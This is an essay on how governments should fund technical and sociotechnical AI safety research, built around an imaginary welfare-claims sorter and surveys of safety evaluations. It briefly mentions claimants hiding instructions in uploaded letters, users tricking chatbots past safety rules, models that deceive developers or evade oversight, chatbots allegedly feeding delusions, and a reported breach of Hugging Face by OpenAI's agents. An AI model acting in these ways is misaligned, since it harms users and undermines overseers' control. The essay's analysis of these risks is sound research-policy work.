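# Social and Technical Research on AI Safety: What Public Money Should Fund and How Joint Research Is Organised

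## What technical and sociotechnical research on AI safety are, and how governments pay for them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates it as an established field to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. Companies that build AI do a good deal of this research. Governments now pay for some of it too, and they have to decide whether to fund studies of AI models, studies of the offices, hospitals and courts where people use them, or both.

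Technical safety research studies the training, testing, internal workings and reliability of AI models and software. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Sociotechnical research studies an AI system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to safety engineering. Engineers once tested each part of a process separately and added up the results to judge the whole. This worked for hazardous materials in closed settings, but it works badly where software and people interact freely, because harm can arise even when every part passes its own test.

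### One system, two sets of questions

Suppose a welfare agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a week. It installs an AI model that processes each form with its attached documents and puts the claim in one of three queues: pay, ask for more evidence, or refer to a fraud investigator. A caseworker looks at each result and can overrule it. (The agency and all its numbers are imaginary.)

Technical researchers would ask questions like these:

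- How often does the model choose the wrong queue, on past claims where the agency knows the right answer?
- Does the error rate rise for claims in a second language, or for rare medical conditions?
- Can a claimant hide an instruction in an uploaded letter that moves the claim to "pay"?
- What computation inside the model leads to a fraud referral?
- Does accuracy hold up after Parliament changes the benefit rules?

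Sociotechnical researchers would ask others:

- How often do caseworkers overrule the model when they have four minutes per claim?
- How many eligible people give up when a letter asks them for more evidence?
- Who answers for a wrong refusal, and can the claimant find out the reason for it?
- If the agency lets its experienced staff go, who sorts the claims on the day the software fails?
- Whose idea of a suspicious claim did the developers build in?

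The last question shows why technical alignment does not settle everything. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) describes technical alignment as a system's capacity to carry out its operator's intentions faithfully, and sociotechnical alignment as a broader matter that includes whose intentions those are. A sorter that is aligned only in the technical sense will help the agency's managers pay less this quarter if that is all they want.

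Neither kind of research can show on its own whether the caseworker's check catches the model's mistakes. Suppose the model puts 400 claims a week in the wrong queue. In 300 of them the mistake is obvious (for example, a payslip marked as missing is in the file), and in 100 it is subtle. Caseworkers catch nine in ten of the obvious mistakes and one in five of the subtle ones, so 110 mistakes reach claimants. Engineers then retrain the model and remove every obvious mistake, which cuts its errors by three quarters, from 400 to 100. But caseworkers who hardly ever see a mistake stop looking, and they catch only one in twenty of those that remain. So 95 mistakes still reach claimants, an improvement of about a seventh. An engineer with only the test results would expect a much safer office, while a sociologist who only watched the caseworkers would see them pass claims without checking them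 but wouldn't know how many were wrong.

Researchers in explainable AI have run into this problem with real systems. They built methods for showing users why a model gave its answer, assuming that people would then work better with it. Bo and colleagues describe later experiments which found that explanations can make people rely too heavily on the model and make worse decisions.

### Three levels of testing

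Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, propose testing safety at three levels, which they call layers. They wrote for generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, sound or video, but say the scheme may also suit other kinds of AI. It fits the claims sorter well enough. They use misinformation as their example throughout.

The first level is capability, meaning what the model can do. Evaluators test the model, its training data or its filters outside ordinary use. They run fixed sets of test questions (benchmarks), ask people to rate outputs, or try to provoke failures. For misinformation, they measure how often the system produces false statements, and for the sorter, how often it chooses the wrong queue.

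The second level is human interaction. Whether a false statement misleads anyone depends on who reads it, what they want it for, and whether the application labels it as machine-made. Tests at this level always need human participants, whether through experiments, user research or monitoring of real use. At the welfare agency, researchers could plant known errors among the claims and count how many caseworkers find.

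The third level, systemic impact, covers effects on institutions, the economy, the environment or society at large. Misinformation might wear down trust in the news, for example, depending partly on whether a country has fact-checkers people believe. Some harms are too small to notice in any single use and show up only across a population. Evaluators study systemic impact through pilot schemes, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations. The agency could introduce the sorter in some towns first, and researchers could then compare appeals, rent arrears and the number of eligible people who never apply.

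Evaluators can work on all three levels at once. The levels do not divide neatly into technical and sociotechnical, because the sociotechnical framework includes capability tests as a necessary but insufficient part of evaluation. Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers to rate four ways of dealing with biased AI decisions in courts, medicine and hiring. The four options cover all three levels. Two concern the model (fairness constraints during training, and bias benchmarks), one tests whether a transparency feature makes a human judge fairer, and one analyses what happened to the people the decisions affected.

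Most of the safety evaluations of generative AI that Weidinger and colleagues had collected by October 2023 were at the first level. That collection is three years old and covers only the evaluations that one group of authors and reviewers knew about. Bo and colleagues still describe research with human subjects as rare in the field, although they note a recent rise in large experiments, such as those on emotional reliance on chatbots.

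A test at any level can also measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its users say it measures. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test for harmful stereotypes that counted associations between pairs of words. Some pairs were harmful, but others were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a high score did not reliably indicate prejudice. The welfare agency could make a similar mistake if it defined fairness as equal rates of fraud referral for men and women. The sorter might pass that test while still asking homeless claimants for proof of address.

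The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a guide for applicants to a British government fund, draws a related distinction between model safety, which is sought by testing and changing the model, and systemic safety, which is sought by protecting the institutions and infrastructure in which people use AI. For misinformation, a companion guide, the AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, contrasts training a model further to make its output more factual with finding ways to build trust in legitimate content even while AI output stays unreliable. The same guide describes sociotechnical research as the broader endeavour, on which systemic safety draws. A study of how caseworkers treat the sorter's advice is sociotechnical however its findings are used, but it becomes work on systemic safety when it helps the agency to, for example, keep a manual process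 ready in case the software fails.

### Subject, disciplines and who has a say

People often call a project "interdisciplinary" or "sociotechnical" without saying whether they mean what it studies, which disciplines its researchers trained in, or which groups have a say in it. A mixed-discipline project has researchers from technical fields and from the social sciences, law or humanities. In multistakeholder research, groups other than academic researchers, such as companies, public bodies, unions or affected people, help set questions, supply data or judge results. Four imaginary projects on the claims sorter show how these three features can vary independently.

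| Project | Subject | Disciplines | Who has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure error rates by claimants' first language | The model | Computer science | The researchers |
| Search for documents that fool the model | The model | Computer science, law, psychology | The researchers |
| Watch caseworkers for a year | The model in its office | Sociology | The researchers and the staff union |
| Analyse appeals before and after the sorter arrived | The benefits system | Computer science | The researchers and a claimants' charity |

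Real programmes mix these features just as unevenly. The British government's Alignment Project has a technical subject, but the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its first 60 grants went to projects in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. In one project, economists at Yale and MIT apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, though part of their work concerns the institutions around those systems. Other research is labelled sociotechnical but mostly studies the model. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) discusses 32 papers of this kind, which treat alignment as a set of safety constraints. Their social part typically consists of harmful prompts, targets for refusal and scoring rubrics, which the researchers often took from older datasets without checking whom those standards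 represent.

Taking part in a study is also different from having a say in it. Bo and colleagues point out that developers routinely train models on human ratings, which makes the raters a training signal. A claimant who tests the agency's new form for an hour is a participant, but she would have a say if she helped decide what the test should look for. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, include this among four questions to put to any branch of AI research, asking how people reach agreement and who gets to help build that agreement.

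### What counts as "AI safety"

The definition of AI safety is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, the "Safety Conception", under which research counts as AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the building and use of AI systems. They think many researchers would agree if asked, but that in practice the field often uses one of two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety wholly or mainly to work on catastrophes from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

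A study of wrongly refused claimants is AI safety research on the Safety Conception but not on the Catastrophic Conception. The Engineering Conception would include a hazard analysis of the agency's office, but not a philosopher's paper on what the sorter ought to aim at. Whether a state may hand such decisions to software at all is a question of legitimacy, which need not depend on harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions of that kind from even the broad definition of AI safety. They also exclude work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed and work on how AI could make life better.

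They argue that a definition of AI safety should do two things. First, it should explain why the accepted parts of the field belong together, which the narrow definitions fail to do. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on present-day models and has no special tie to catastrophe. Hate speech and bomb-making instructions from a language model, for example, can have the same cause, the text it was trained on. Theoretical work on whether an AI system would seek power is central to the field but is not engineering. Second, the definition should help to reduce harm. They argue that a field should do this better by ranking projects by the harm each would prevent than by excluding some in advance. Some may worry that work on catastrophes would then lose out, but they reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and could still rank highly on merit.

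The second step is less secure than the first. It assumes that reviewers can compare the harm prevented by an audit of benefit decisions with the harm prevented by a study of deception in future models, which is very hard. Separately, Fearnley and Habli (2025) warn in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that if everything is a safety issue, the concept stops being useful in practice. Safety engineers traditionally used the word to mean freedom from unacceptable risk to health, property and the environment. In AI, it has spread to systemic injustice, human extinction and milder harms to mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli do not call this change progress or decline.

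Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the borders of a field affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research, and whom governments consult as experts. They also describe how the "safety" label can affect who gets funded. In their example, two teams run much the same experiment on a current model, but only one argues that the result will help prevent future catastrophes. If the managers of a safety fund hold the Catastrophic Conception, only that team seems to be doing safety research, and the people who add such arguments are mostly those who already share the managers' view. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore advise funders to stay open to proposals without that framing, in the spirit of a 2023 call by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson to widen the field.

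This account of how money might flow is plausible, but it is not based on a count of grants. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) still lists the influence of funding sources on the split between AI safety and AI ethics as an open question. Published work also looks broader than the Catastrophic Conception suggests. In a review of papers described in Tech Policy Press's *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

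### The funder's instruments

In an **open grant call**, the funder publishes a topic, a budget limit and rules on who may apply. Researchers propose projects, reviewers assess them, and the funder chooses. For its systemic safety grants, the AI Safety Institute used reviewers from outside government, allowed for a partial lottery at the shortlisting stage, and made the final decision itself. An open call can bring in ideas that officials would not have thought of. But it can fund only what people submit, so the wording of the topic and the eligibility rules strongly influence which proposals reviewers see.

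A **reserved share** is a fixed part of a programme's budget that the funder may spend only on one kind of research. If a £50 million programme reserves 5 per cent for social research, £2.5 million goes there even if reviewers prefer every technical proposal. The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, is an older precedent. Somebody has to decide which projects qualify, and the outcome depends heavily on whether the rule refers to subjects or to disciplines. Social scientists can use money reserved for their discipline to work on models, while computer scientists can receive money reserved for social questions.

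**In-house institute.** A government can also employ the researchers itself. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Officials can redirect such a body quickly, and companies may show it models they would not show a university. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and count similar bodies in ten other countries. But they stress that the institute relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share their models.

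A **consortium** is a group of organisations that carry out one research programme together, under an agreement about who does what, who receives the money and who owns the results. For the claims sorter, a consortium might include a university, the welfare agency, the software supplier and a claimants' charity. The agency could supply records that the university would struggle to get alone, but it would also have an interest in how the findings look. Ordinary grants can have similar rules. In the British systemic safety call, international partners could receive at most 30 per cent of a grant, and outside "project partners" normally had to contribute money or help without receiving any of the grant themselves.

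**Pooled fund with companies.** Governments, companies and charities pay into one fund, and a single process picks the projects. The Alignment Project works this way and has more than £27 million. The AI Security Institute's list of its backers includes public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several charitable funders. Pooling makes public money go further and spares researchers from applying to each backer separately. It also means that AI companies help pay for research into the safety of their own kind of product. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution at $7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the total, and states that the money does not influence the selection process. A company can still choose which subjects to support, because it knows a fund's purpose before joining.

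## The 2023 proposal to treat AI safety as a social as well as a technical problem

In 2023, as chatbots such as ChatGPT spread, governments looked to AI safety researchers for advice. The British government had just put £100 million into a new Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute, and was planning an international summit. AI companies were reportedly spending heavily on safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, objected to the prevailing technical agenda in *Science*. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), they argued that this agenda could not answer critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the present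 and future dangers of advanced AI.

Under the 2023 proposal, technical research would continue. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports on a Stanford meeting that Lazar helped to organise in November 2023. Lazar told the meeting that the best hope for setting goals such as safety lay in combining deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

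In September 2023 the British taskforce announced that it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, accepted that the government needed such experts but doubted that they would be enough. They noted that engineers had designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and that women died in the resulting cars at far higher rates. They also cited pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood and routinely failed to detect dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the Covid pandemic.

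Filled out with the arguments of others who share it, Lazar and Nelson's case comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm an AI system does depends on how people use it and on the institutions around it, as well as on the model.
2. Research on models alone cannot find the causes that lie in use and institutions.
3. Choosing which harms matter most is a political decision, and technical expertise gives nobody special authority to make it.
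4. So public money for AI safety should also pay for social research, and more people should help to set the agenda.

The abstract of the *Science* article calls for a different approach to safety but does not propose a budget, so the part of step 4 about money is an inference.

### Harm from the model and harm from its use

Roel Dobbe, who works on AI and public policy at Delft University of Technology, gives premise 1 an engineering basis. His paper *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts of the risks from general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). Dobbe draws on system safety, a discipline whose best-known proponent is the engineer Nancy Leveson. System safety engineers manage hazards over the whole life of a system, and they count operators, managers, work instructions and even the legal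 setting among the things that make it safe or unsafe.

Dobbe mainly criticises AI researchers for confusing safety with reliability. A single component is reliable if it does what its designers meant it to do, but safety is a property only of the whole system in its surroundings. He argues that reliability is not sufficient for safety, because a very accurate facial recognition system can do grave harm when somebody uses it to persecute a minority. Reliability is not necessary either. Weather models in aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Similarly, a mediocre claims sorter would do little damage if the welfare agency never stopped a payment until somebody had read the file properly.

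Some technical researchers agree that AI safety is a social as well as a technical problem. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper writes that safety is not a property of a model. He adds that it suits AI companies to present catastrophic risk as an alignment problem, because solving it their way could also make them very rich and powerful. This incentive is a reason to scrutinise the companies' claims, but it does not show that the claims are wrong.

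Since 2025, several families in the United States have sued OpenAI over their relatives' use of ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot fed delusions or encouraged suicide, and that the company designed it defectively and failed to warn people of the risks. OpenAI has replied that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards support. If the allegations are true, the harm depended partly on who was using the chatbot and what the company had told them about it, and partly on what the model wrote, which engineers can change. The suits therefore fit the "as well as" wording of premise 1 better than any claim that the model hardly matters.

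A recent test gives a rough estimate of how much a chatbot's use affects its potential harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers, then weighted the results by how many teenagers each product probably reaches. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard in 12.5 per cent of cases. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, because its estimated share of users was 59 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the Anthropic model.

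These figures are illustrative. Yu and colleagues had to assume how often teenagers ask for such advice, and the AI model's grades for the replies exactly matched an expert's on only 77 per cent of 30 sampled items. The figures are estimates of exposure to poor replies, not counts of injuries. The additional information used here was market data, which can be collected without a sociologist.

A more serious objection is that some dangers would come from the model under any institution. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for technical safety research, gives the example of a novice playing chess against a grandmaster, whom we should expect to win. If AI systems become much more intelligent than people and do not share human interests, we should likewise expect those interests to lose out, and a well-run office and an honest regulator would not obviously prevent this.

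Defenders of premise 1 can reply that institutions decide whether anyone builds such a system, how fast, what it can reach and who can switch it off. Competition weakens these checks, as the International AI Safety Report acknowledges. I think this reply is correct but answers only half of the objection. A government can delay a dangerous system, but someone still has to work out how to align it before people can use it safely. Institutions therefore matter enormously for benefit decisions and perhaps much less for a system that can evade whoever runs it.

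Dobbe would reject even this division. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, since nobody can state what safety requires without knowing the setting, and he suggests that safety-critical services may do better with simpler software. That advice is sensible for many services. But his claim about general-purpose AI seems too strong, because some properties of a model, such as a tendency to deceive its own developers, are bad in almost every setting and are a concern before anyone has decided where to use it.

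### What tests of models leave out

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, since a researcher who studies only the model will not observe the people who use it. A funder needs to know whether researchers have in fact neglected those people, and four published counts provide evidence. The earliest was Weidinger and colleagues' survey, with its three levels of testing. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended it with a more systematic search. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers publish about their models with what others publish. The newest is by Yu and colleagues, who reviewed benchmarks before they built their own.

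| Count | Material | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Evaluations known to the group by 10 October 2023 | Tests of human interaction and systemic impact are "rare" | Depends on what the group knew |
| Rauh and colleagues | More than 200 evaluations from 2018 to December 2023 | For several kinds of risk, tests cover only the model | English-language publications only |
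| Reuel and colleagues | 186 developers' release reports and 248 later sources | Average detail on social impacts: 0.77 out of 3 for developers, 2.64 for third parties | Leaves out effects that appear only in use |
| Yu and colleagues | 210 safety benchmarks | 68 per cent use a single exchange; 81 per cent test only risks defined in advance | Benchmarks only, so no field studies |

The counts all support the same conclusion, but they are less independent than they look because the two earliest come from largely the same team at Google DeepMind. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully a report describes an evaluation, regardless of the evaluation's quality. None of the later counts repeats the division into three levels, so nobody seems to know what proportion of safety evaluations in 2026 involve users or society.

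Yu and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed consist of one prompt and one reply, which is the nearest thing to an update. Such a test cannot detect a chatbot feeding a user's delusion over several weeks. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks manually and advise readers to treat the exact figures as indications of a trend.

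Even among tests that involve people, most are exercises in which testers play a malicious user and try to provoke bad output, according to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024). These exercises don't cover ordinary users who trust the machine too much. The version of that paper on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site, *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human AI systems*, adds that about 9 per cent of papers at two leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2023 involved human data, a share it describes as growing. Researchers are working to fill the gap with projects such as *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform that rates AI systems for their physical, psychological and social effects on users, from harm to active benefit.

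The numbers in the table do not show that social research needs more money, because they count publications and do not measure funding or value. Anyone can run an existing benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, whereas a field study of caseworkers takes a year. Benchmark studies would therefore outnumber field studies even if the two kinds of research had equal budgets, and one good field study might be worth fifty benchmark studies.

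The counts alone are not enough to answer this objection. But Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models, and the interviews suggest that incentives are part of the explanation. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental effects because the subject has become sensitive. Developers did report those effects in some detail until about the third quarter of 2023, so a lack of methods is unlikely to explain the later decline.

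Ten interviews, mainly in Europe and North America, are limited evidence, but they are relevant to additionality, the research that happens only because a given funder paid for it. If companies have little reason to study a harm, public money for studying it is less likely to replace work they would have done anyway. Google DeepMind (2023) itself assigns the main responsibility for testing systemic impact to third parties, who need funding to do it.

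Money will not close every gap, though. Only 8 per cent of developers' reports covered the labour of the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders could add almost nothing because the companies hold the information. Even a well-funded sociologist would need a disclosure law or a company's cooperation to get it. Rauh and colleagues argue that where access is possible, the methods already exist, including ethnography, long-term studies of users and behavioural experiments (such as trials in which members of the public use a chatbot for medical advice).

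### Who decides which risks count

Lazar and Nelson ask in their title on whose terms AI should be safe. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already argued that AI developers need a democratic way to take account of different people's values and needs. Vallor and Luger applied the point to the 2023 summit, which was to focus on "significant harm" from frontier models and leave out systems that officials considered low-risk. They asked who decides which harms are significant, and for whom the risk is low.

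In American policy, "AI safety" can mean very different things. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts SB 1047, a California bill concerned with catastrophic risk, with restrictions on the supply of advanced chips to China, which some also defend as a safety measure. The two aims can conflict, because rivalry with China may increase the risk of catastrophe as much as reduce it. An official who funds "AI safety" without choosing between them probably leaves that choice to someone else.

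Premise 3 is about ranking harms, which is different from measuring them. Whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen is a matter of fact and does not depend on a vote. But suppose one project would prevent 1,000 wrongful benefit refusals a year, and another would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. Machine learning experts can help to estimate both numbers (the second very roughly), but their training does not tell them how to weigh one against the other.

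Premise 3 does not by itself show that more people should take part in the decision, because ministers make political choices about research all the time and answer to parliament for them. Defenders need a further argument for wider participation, and one comes from technical AI safety.

Valenzuela and Harding describe an argument that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented at the Stanford workshop, based on his work with Simon Zhuang. In it, a person cares about *n* features of the world and values them by a function *U*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). Some features are hard to measure, so she gives an AI system a proxy that contains only the first *k* features. The system then raises the measured features at the expense of the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under mild assumptions, this eventually leads to states that are arbitrarily bad by her true function *U*. If each feature is instead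 the concern of a different person, the same mathematics implies that anyone whose concern is missing from the proxy ends up worse off than before, not just without the benefits.

If the agency scores the claims sorter on staff time and overpayments, asking claimants for one more document will nearly always look like an improvement, because the score doesn't count the hours they spend finding it.

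The proof, however, depends on the features being independent, and members of the workshop audience pointed out that the conclusion may fail if they aren't. A clearer form, for instance, saves staff and claimants time. The argument also supports including claimants' interests in the score, but a conscientious official could do that without giving claimants a seat on any panel. The case for a seat is that officials often don't know what to measure until somebody tells them.

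Critics of participation have two practical complaints: that it slows research down, and that it may be only decoration. People at the workshop took both seriously. One question was how to stop consultation from going on so long that it delays justice. Others concerned two company projects that asked the public to help write rules for chatbots:

- Google DeepMind researchers ran discussion groups with members of four marginalised groups in the United States. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written, and participants said that they felt empowered. But researchers drew up the final rules, and the audience questioned whether a leading AI company could give such a process legitimacy.
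- Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's own, and it showed slightly less bias on a standard test. The project kept only rules with enough agreement, which may favour majority views.

The second project is some evidence that public input need not make a model worse. Neither project is much evidence about research funding, because participants chose rules for a chatbot and weren't asked which studies to fund. The delay from consultation probably depends on how often a funder consults. Asking claimants once what a five-year programme should study would delay it very little, while sending every grant to a citizens' assembly could bring it to a halt. The obvious test of whether consultation is merely decorative is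 whether a funder ever changes its plans because of what it hears.

### From the argument to a budget

If a government accepts all this and sets up a panel to award grants for sociotechnical research, the panel may find the word "sociotechnical" too vague to be of much use. Almost any study of AI and people could qualify, and applicants will quickly learn to add the label.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) is a good test of this complaint. It lists 15 proposals, seven on governance, five on understanding AI systems and three on improving their social impact. Several are specific enough to go straight into a call for applications, such as studying AI accidents in their social context, working out what support whistleblowers at AI companies need, and evaluating the reward models that turn human ratings into a training signal. But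 the list also includes interpretability, which technical researchers already regard as their own field. The individual topics would give the panel more guidance than the word "sociotechnical".

Most of the discussion behind the agenda took place at one workshop in Berkeley in 2023. Curtis and colleagues dropped ideas that had little support among participants, or that nobody was available to explain in depth. That is a reasonable way to write a paper, but it means the agenda reflects who took part. Curtis and colleagues are aware of the general problem. They warn against "democracy washing" and want researchers to test which forms of public deliberation work, and then to give those processes real power over decisions about AI.

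A funding panel could also make the idea more precise by requiring every applicant to say where their project would intervene and what change they expect to see there. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* lists data sets, models, organisational processes and professional training as places to intervene. Judging success would still be difficult. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that technical expertise cannot replace sociotechnical expertise, but it notes that safety bodies in many high-risk industries have clear measures of success and leaves open how AI could acquire them. The term "AI safety" is vague too, since researchers disagree about what it means, but funders still write calls for it.

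Data & Society, an American research institute, has used the sociotechnical argument to advise governments. In *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, Chen and Metcalf recommend public funding for research on the economic, environmental, social and political impacts of AI. They also want continuing evaluations of real deployments alongside technical audits, and an "AI workforce" that includes scholars trained to study social life empirically. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) cites similar advice from the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which wanted federal help to build a research base ranging from technical audits for vulnerabilities to controlled tests with people.

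Chen and Metcalf would also ban AI from areas such as public benefits decisions, which would leave no claims sorter to study. They may be right, but the ban rests on a judgement about what is at stake and would apply however accurate the AI was. Their recommendation to stop using AI wherever it has not been shown to work in practice, however, does depend on the kind of research they want governments to fund.

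Dobbe also warns about how the work is organised. He criticises the International AI Safety Report for concentrating on technical remedies, and the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI for putting technical and non-technical measures in separate working groups. He notes that the draft code was then split in the same way. But a large job has to be divided somehow, and a report can leave a subject to others without dismissing it. An earlier version of the report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), left political, legal and social measures out of its scope but called them "equally important" and closely intertwined with technical ones.

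Dobbe answers that funding technical and social research separately misses how the two sides interact. A government could give £90 million to engineers and £10 million to sociologists, and still nobody might study why caseworkers stop checking as the sorter improves. He thinks the government should pay for projects that examine both sides together, and that a separate fund for social research could even make the division worse.

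The argument justifies spending some public money on social research. If part of the harm from AI arises in offices, homes and markets, and tests of models cannot show it, then a safety budget with nothing for social research will miss that part. But the argument is consistent with a share of 2 per cent or 60 per cent. Dobbe and Chen and Metcalf suggest no figure, and it is hard to see how they could derive one from their argument. A funder would need to know how much harm the next million pounds would prevent in each field, what companies would pay for anyway, and how many capable researchers are free to do the work. The developers' interviews give a little support for funding social research, since companies seem to leave some of it undone, but they provide no evidence on how much alignment research companies leave undone.

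## The proposal to spend public money on alignment first

Lazar and Nelson wanted a wider agenda, but others want governments to put new money into alignment before anything else. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) calls for a drastic increase in public funding for alignment. Fox, who works on AI policy at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, uses the term broadly to include anything that gives society more control over powerful AI and makes a catastrophe less likely, such as stopping users from tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) had already advised governments and charities on which alignment research to support.

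The strongest case for spending public money on alignment first consists of four claims: the technical problem is unsolved and urgent, companies spend too little on safety research that earns them nothing, public money can help where politics blocks regulation, and outsiders can check the results.

### Urgency and blocked regulation

Fox starts from the fact that nobody knows how to reliably control increasingly advanced AI systems. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute that alignment is still unsolved and that many of the properties that let people oversee AI models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

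Supporters can give two reasons to fund alignment research first. Nobody can undo a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, whereas a welfare agency can repay a claimant it wrongly refused. Institutions also need technical tools, since a regulator can't enforce a rule against deceptive models without a reliable test for deception.

Fox's main argument is political. Before the 2008 financial crisis and in the early years of social media, insiders knew about the dangers well before the public did. Fox thinks AI is following the same pattern. While voters take little notice, politicians gain little from safety rules, and companies have time to make themselves hard to regulate. The economy comes to depend on these companies, armed forces adopt their products, and the companies may use AI to build better AI faster than governments can react.

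Research grants avoid much of this trouble. Hardly anyone objects to preventing engineered pandemics or cyberattacks on power stations, so Fox expects the subject to stay out of party politics. Countries without a leading AI company could also take part, perhaps in return for access to models.

This advantage of grants over regulation may not last. Fox expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, such as an accident that made voters demand action. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the nonprofit Redwood Research had investigated how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Incidents like this could make regulation possible again.

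Fox also argues that alignment is cheap. He estimated global spending on it, including by companies, at less than $400 million a year. He added $100 million for government institutes to an estimate of at most $176 million for charities, companies and universities, then left a generous margin. In 2024, venture capital investment in AI start-ups was more than 300 times his estimate.

He proposes a Global Alignment Fund. Eleven countries that have set up AI safety institutes, or promised to, would each add 1 per cent of their public research spending. Their combined GDP is about $60 trillion, and Fox assumes that governments pay for about a fifth of all research and development. He gives only a range for how much of GDP goes on research, from 0.65 per cent in India to 4.93 per cent in South Korea. If the average is 3 per cent, the fund would receive

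$60 trillion × 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.01 = $3.6 billion a year,

which would raise the world total about tenfold.

Fox infers from the low starting figure that easy discoveries remain. They may, but a field can also be small because few people know how to make progress in it. He doesn't assume that alignment is solvable, and says policymakers would learn something important if a major effort failed. But that is true only if they can tell why it failed. A disappointing five-year programme might mean that alignment is impossible, or just that the reviewers backed the wrong ideas.

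### Whether outsiders can check the results

Some alignment research is unusually easy to check. Theoretical work has more sources of "ground truth" than work that tries to raise a test score, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, by the alignment nonprofit Resolution. If a mathematician proves that a training method rules out a certain kind of deception, other mathematicians can check the proof line by line, and a computer can often do it for them. By contrast, repeating a year of fieldwork among caseworkers takes another year, and the second office will differ from the first.

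However, a correct proof about an idealised AI system may not apply to a real one. Guest and colleagues also say that reductions in large-scale risk may be harder to see than improvements in usefulness, because the relevant failures are rare and depend on conditions that developers can't reproduce before release. Some social results are easy to check, such as the number of refusals that a tribunal overturned. So particular projects in both fields have easily checked results, and a panel of reviewers could reward this directly.

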